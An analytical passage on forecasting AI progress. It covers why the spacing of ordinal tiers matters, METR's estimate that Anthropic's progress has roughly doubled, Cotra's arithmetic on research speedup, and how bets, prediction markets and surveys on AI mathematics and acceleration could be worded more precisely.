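With an ordinal scale, even the claim that progress is speeding up may depend on the numbers assigned to the levels. Suppose the best AI result rises by one of Google DeepMind's significance levels every year. The table converts the levels into points in two ways, both of which keep them in the right order.

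| Year | Best result | Points, version A | Gain | Points, version B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 0 | 0 | | 0 | |
| 2 | Level 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Level 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | Level 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | Level 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 1 |

Progress speeds up every year in version A and slows down every year in version B. The original levels give no reason to prefer either version. Numbering them 0 to 4 would make progress look steady, but spacing the levels equally is also a choice.

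Averages have the same problem. Suppose one system produces a Level 0 result and a Level 4 result, while another produces two Level 2 results. The first system averages 5 points in both versions. The second averages 3 in version A and 7 in version B, so which system is ahead depends on the choice of points.

A forecaster can avoid the problem by reporting the share of results at or above each level. The uneven system does better at Level 3, which half of its results and none of the consistent system's meet or exceed. At Level 2 the consistent system does better, with 100% of its results at or above the level compared with 50% for the uneven system. These shares are the same in both versions.

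### METR's estimate that progress has doubled

The most widely discussed claim about the speed of AI progress in late 2026 depends on the spacing of a scale. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data.

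The unit is a point on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

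"Twice as fast" makes sense on an interval scale, because changing the zero or the size of a point doesn't change the ratio between two gains. But the comparison requires a point to represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. If points above the October 2025 level represented half as much ability as those below it, progress would not have sped up. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the spacing near the top harder to estimate.

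A doubling of the yearly gain in points looks far larger when converted to hours. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong forum thread, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before the acceleration. When Epoch AI launched its own index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If the same held for AECI, the horizon would previously have doubled three times a year, growing 8-fold, and would now double 5.8 times a year, growing about 56-fold. The conversion is probably out of date, since it implies a doubling every two months and The Information reported one every 3.6 months.

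The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. When METR added models from all developers, the speedup fell to 1.4 times. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier Anthropic estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz accepts that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no change in speed. In dprkay's fit, which allows for both, progress after the jump is 1.63 times as fast as before.

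The cause is also disputed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold acceleration that year, when reasoning models appeared, and that Anthropic's did not. Anthropic may simply have had the same acceleration a year later. METR thinks AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the speedup but calls this judgement very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check which explanation is better.

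Some acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, since the 95% interval is well above 1 and METR had more evidence than it could publish. Whether the speedup has reached 2 is less certain, and it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of Anthropic's report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the choice of analysis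 would decide a forecasting question with a cutoff at exactly 2.

### What a doubling means for research

Cotra argues that for capability progress to become twice as fast, researchers' work must speed up by much more than that, perhaps tenfold, because it is only one of the inputs.

Cotra measures capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose compute and algorithms each contributed one unit of growth a year. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, doubling total growth from two units to four requires three units from algorithms, so algorithms must improve three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the growth, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

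Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

A company needs four to nine times the labour to produce two to three times the output with the same computing power. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which is consistent with her estimate, although people may overestimate how much a new tool helps them.

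The answer is sensitive to the assumptions. If labour had an exponent of two-thirds instead of one-half, tripling output would take about 5 times as much labour instead of 9. With an exponent of one-third, it would take 27 times as much. If the calculation starts from METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers and assumes that compute and algorithms contribute equally, research labour would need to rise only about threefold, before any adjustment for ideas becoming harder to find.

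Even a tenfold speedup at one AI company would not mean a tenfold increase in science, because the estimate covers tasks with clear answers. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) works well in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

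### Writing a question that tiers can settle

Forecasters don't need to know the distance between tiers if they ask only whether a result reaches one. A good question specifies a list of problems, a tier, a rule for autonomy, a budget and a date. For example:

*By December 31, 2027, will one AI system have solved at least one problem that Epoch AI rated a major advance or higher on July 31, 2026, with no human input beyond the problem statement and a computing cost of at most $10,000, including failed attempts at that problem?*

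A fixed list prevents people from choosing problems after they know which ones AI can solve. In Mowshowitz's post on the Riemann proof, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people could dismiss earlier successes as famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but they can't dismiss the Riemann hypothesis this way because it was the challenge people had most often named in advance.

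The question should use the tier from a saved copy of the list. Otherwise an editor could change the answer by downgrading a problem after AI solves it, as Epoch AI did when it removed the hypergraph problem. The autonomy rule also needs a default for missing evidence. A result could count as not autonomous unless the company publishes its prompts, which would give companies a reason to publish them.

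"Solved" also needs a definition. In AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes, says formal verification alone does not satisfy its rules. Mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. Two forecasters could therefore agree on what happened in November 2026 and still disagree about whether AI had solved the Riemann hypothesis. The example question could require a solution to pass Epoch AI's checking program by the deadline, which would avoid waiting for a journal or prize committee.

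### First success or success rate

The example question is about a first success. Such questions are easy to settle, but the answer depends on how many times people try. If a system has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 10% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and is almost certain to succeed in 10,000. The budget limits how many attempts each company can make, but several companies may each spend the full amount.

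A success rate is the share of a fixed list of problems that one system solves under fixed conditions. It changes gradually, so it can reveal a trend before any famous result. The share solved by at least one AI can be higher than any single system's rate. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that in the initial round of First Proof, OpenAI's model appeared to solve five of the ten problems and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, and that each solved multiple problems the other could not. If those solutions are correct, the two systems together solved at least 80% of the problems, although neither exceeded 60%.

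Forecasters can extrapolate a success rate by converting it to odds, which grow by a constant factor if latent ability rises steadily. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, so its odds of success were about 0.03. If the odds doubled every four months, they would be eight times as high after a year, and a new system would solve about 20% of the same problems. The doubling time is an assumption, and the starting rate is also uncertain. Astra's true rate could be between 0.4% and 10%, so the forecast for next year would range from 3% to 47%. Testing on more problems would narrow this range more than improving the formula would.

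A forecast about a success rate is much harder to settle without a list of problems. *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, asks whether AI will be more likely than a human mathematician to solve a "typical" open conjecture within a fixed time. It doesn't specify the conjectures or the time, and the question's creator, a doctoral student, will decide the answer. Traders gave it an 18% chance for the end of 2030. Drawing 50 conjectures at random and giving people and AI systems a year to work on them would make the success rates measurable.

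### The bet between Litt and Besiroglu

In March 2025, Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, that AI would not be able to write first-rate mathematics papers by March 2030. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms. For Besiroglu to win, AI would have to be able to produce number theory papers as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, published in 2025. It would have to work without detailed mathematical guidance and spend no more than $100,000 on computing per paper. Litt would be the judge.

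Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750. At those odds, Litt would profit on average only if AI's chance of success was below 25%. In February 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quoted Litt as expecting to lose. Litt conceded in early August, after OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems.

AI had not yet met the terms of the bet. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt said that "it still has not happened", but that he expected it very soon. His concession is therefore a well-informed mathematician's forecast, and forecasters should not record August 2026 as the month AI reached the level of the *Annals*.

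The bet specified a budget, a date and an autonomy rule but no list of problems, which left its central term unclear. Litt told Be Giant he had imagined that a model that could produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. Instead, the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. He had already raised this problem in a comment on Besiroglu's market, writing that it wasn't clear how to settle the question if models could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not others. He intended to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases.

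Commenters also disagreed about whether one success was enough or AI had to reach a certain success rate. One trader asked whether AI had to produce more than one such paper in a few thousand attempts, or whether the expected cost of each paper had to be at most $100,000. If each attempt cost $100,000 and one in 100 succeeded, AI would pass under the first interpretation, but each good paper would cost $10 million on average. Litt said the ability had to be repeatable, but that an autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis should be enough on its own. Alpöge's proof doesn't clearly qualify for this exception, because he guided Claude.

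Besiroglu's market gave AI a 63% chance in April 2026, four months before Litt conceded. Both bettors could have learned more from a question about how many of 20 named number theory problems AI would solve each year. Litt would have seen that progress was fast but uneven, instead of having to decide whether a small part counted.

### The market on Epoch AI's breakthrough tier

Manifold's *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on an unsolved math problem* resolves to yes if AI solves a problem in the "breakthrough" significance tier of Epoch AI's collection by the end of 2027, before any human does. In March 2026, traders put the chance at 49%.

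The tier gives the question a clear standard, but the list of problems isn't fixed, because any breakthrough problems that Epoch AI adds later also count. If AI has an independent 10% chance of solving each problem by the deadline, the chance of at least one success is 27% with three problems and 57% with eight. The market price could therefore rise because Epoch AI added problems, even if people's expectations of AI hadn't changed.

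The rule for credit has changed as well. In January, the market's creator promised to follow Epoch AI's decision on whether AI gets credit, and to decide personally if Epoch AI was unclear. Epoch AI had no label for joint work then. In September it introduced "human + AI", so traders now have to guess how the creator would treat such a solution. The market also has no limit on cost. It can still usefully forecast when a milestone will arrive, but it isn't a good measure of how fast AI is improving.

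### Different readings of "3X acceleration"

Forecasters can also disagree because they understand a question differently. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). METR ran the survey that year with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions. The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

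The organisers defined "3X acceleration" as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew tenfold each year from 2018 to 2024, or a millionfold in total, 3X acceleration would require at least millionfold growth in two years, or a thousandfold each year. Someone who misread the term as tripling the yearly growth factor, from 10 to 30, would expect only a 900-fold increase in two years, less than a thousandth of the required growth.

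Effective compute is also hard to measure across very different models. Measuring it means estimating how much more compute the old algorithms would have needed to match the new model's performance. No single benchmark covers both models, so the organisers imagined a panel of experts comparing the models' economic value. Each forecaster had to guess what that panel would decide.

The written explanations suggest that some participants interpreted the terms differently despite this care. The experts generally thought that a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were divided. On the follow-up questions about effects on society, people who gave different probabilities may therefore have been imagining different events.

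The experts and superforecasters agreed more when the organisers described a concrete achievement. Supposing that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave a median 20.5% chance of a threefold acceleration and the superforecasters gave 18%. With so few participants, a handful of different answers could shift these medians, but the result suggests that much of the original gap came from different expectations about what AI would be able to do.

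METR's November 2026 estimate can't answer the pilot's question because it compares AECI gains at one company with those from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the pilot uses effective compute and a baseline from 2018 to 2024. Even if a threefold speedup in AECI were measured, forecasters would still disagree about how to convert it to effective compute. A future survey could avoid this by naming the index, saving the version used for the baseline and giving participants a worked example before they answer.
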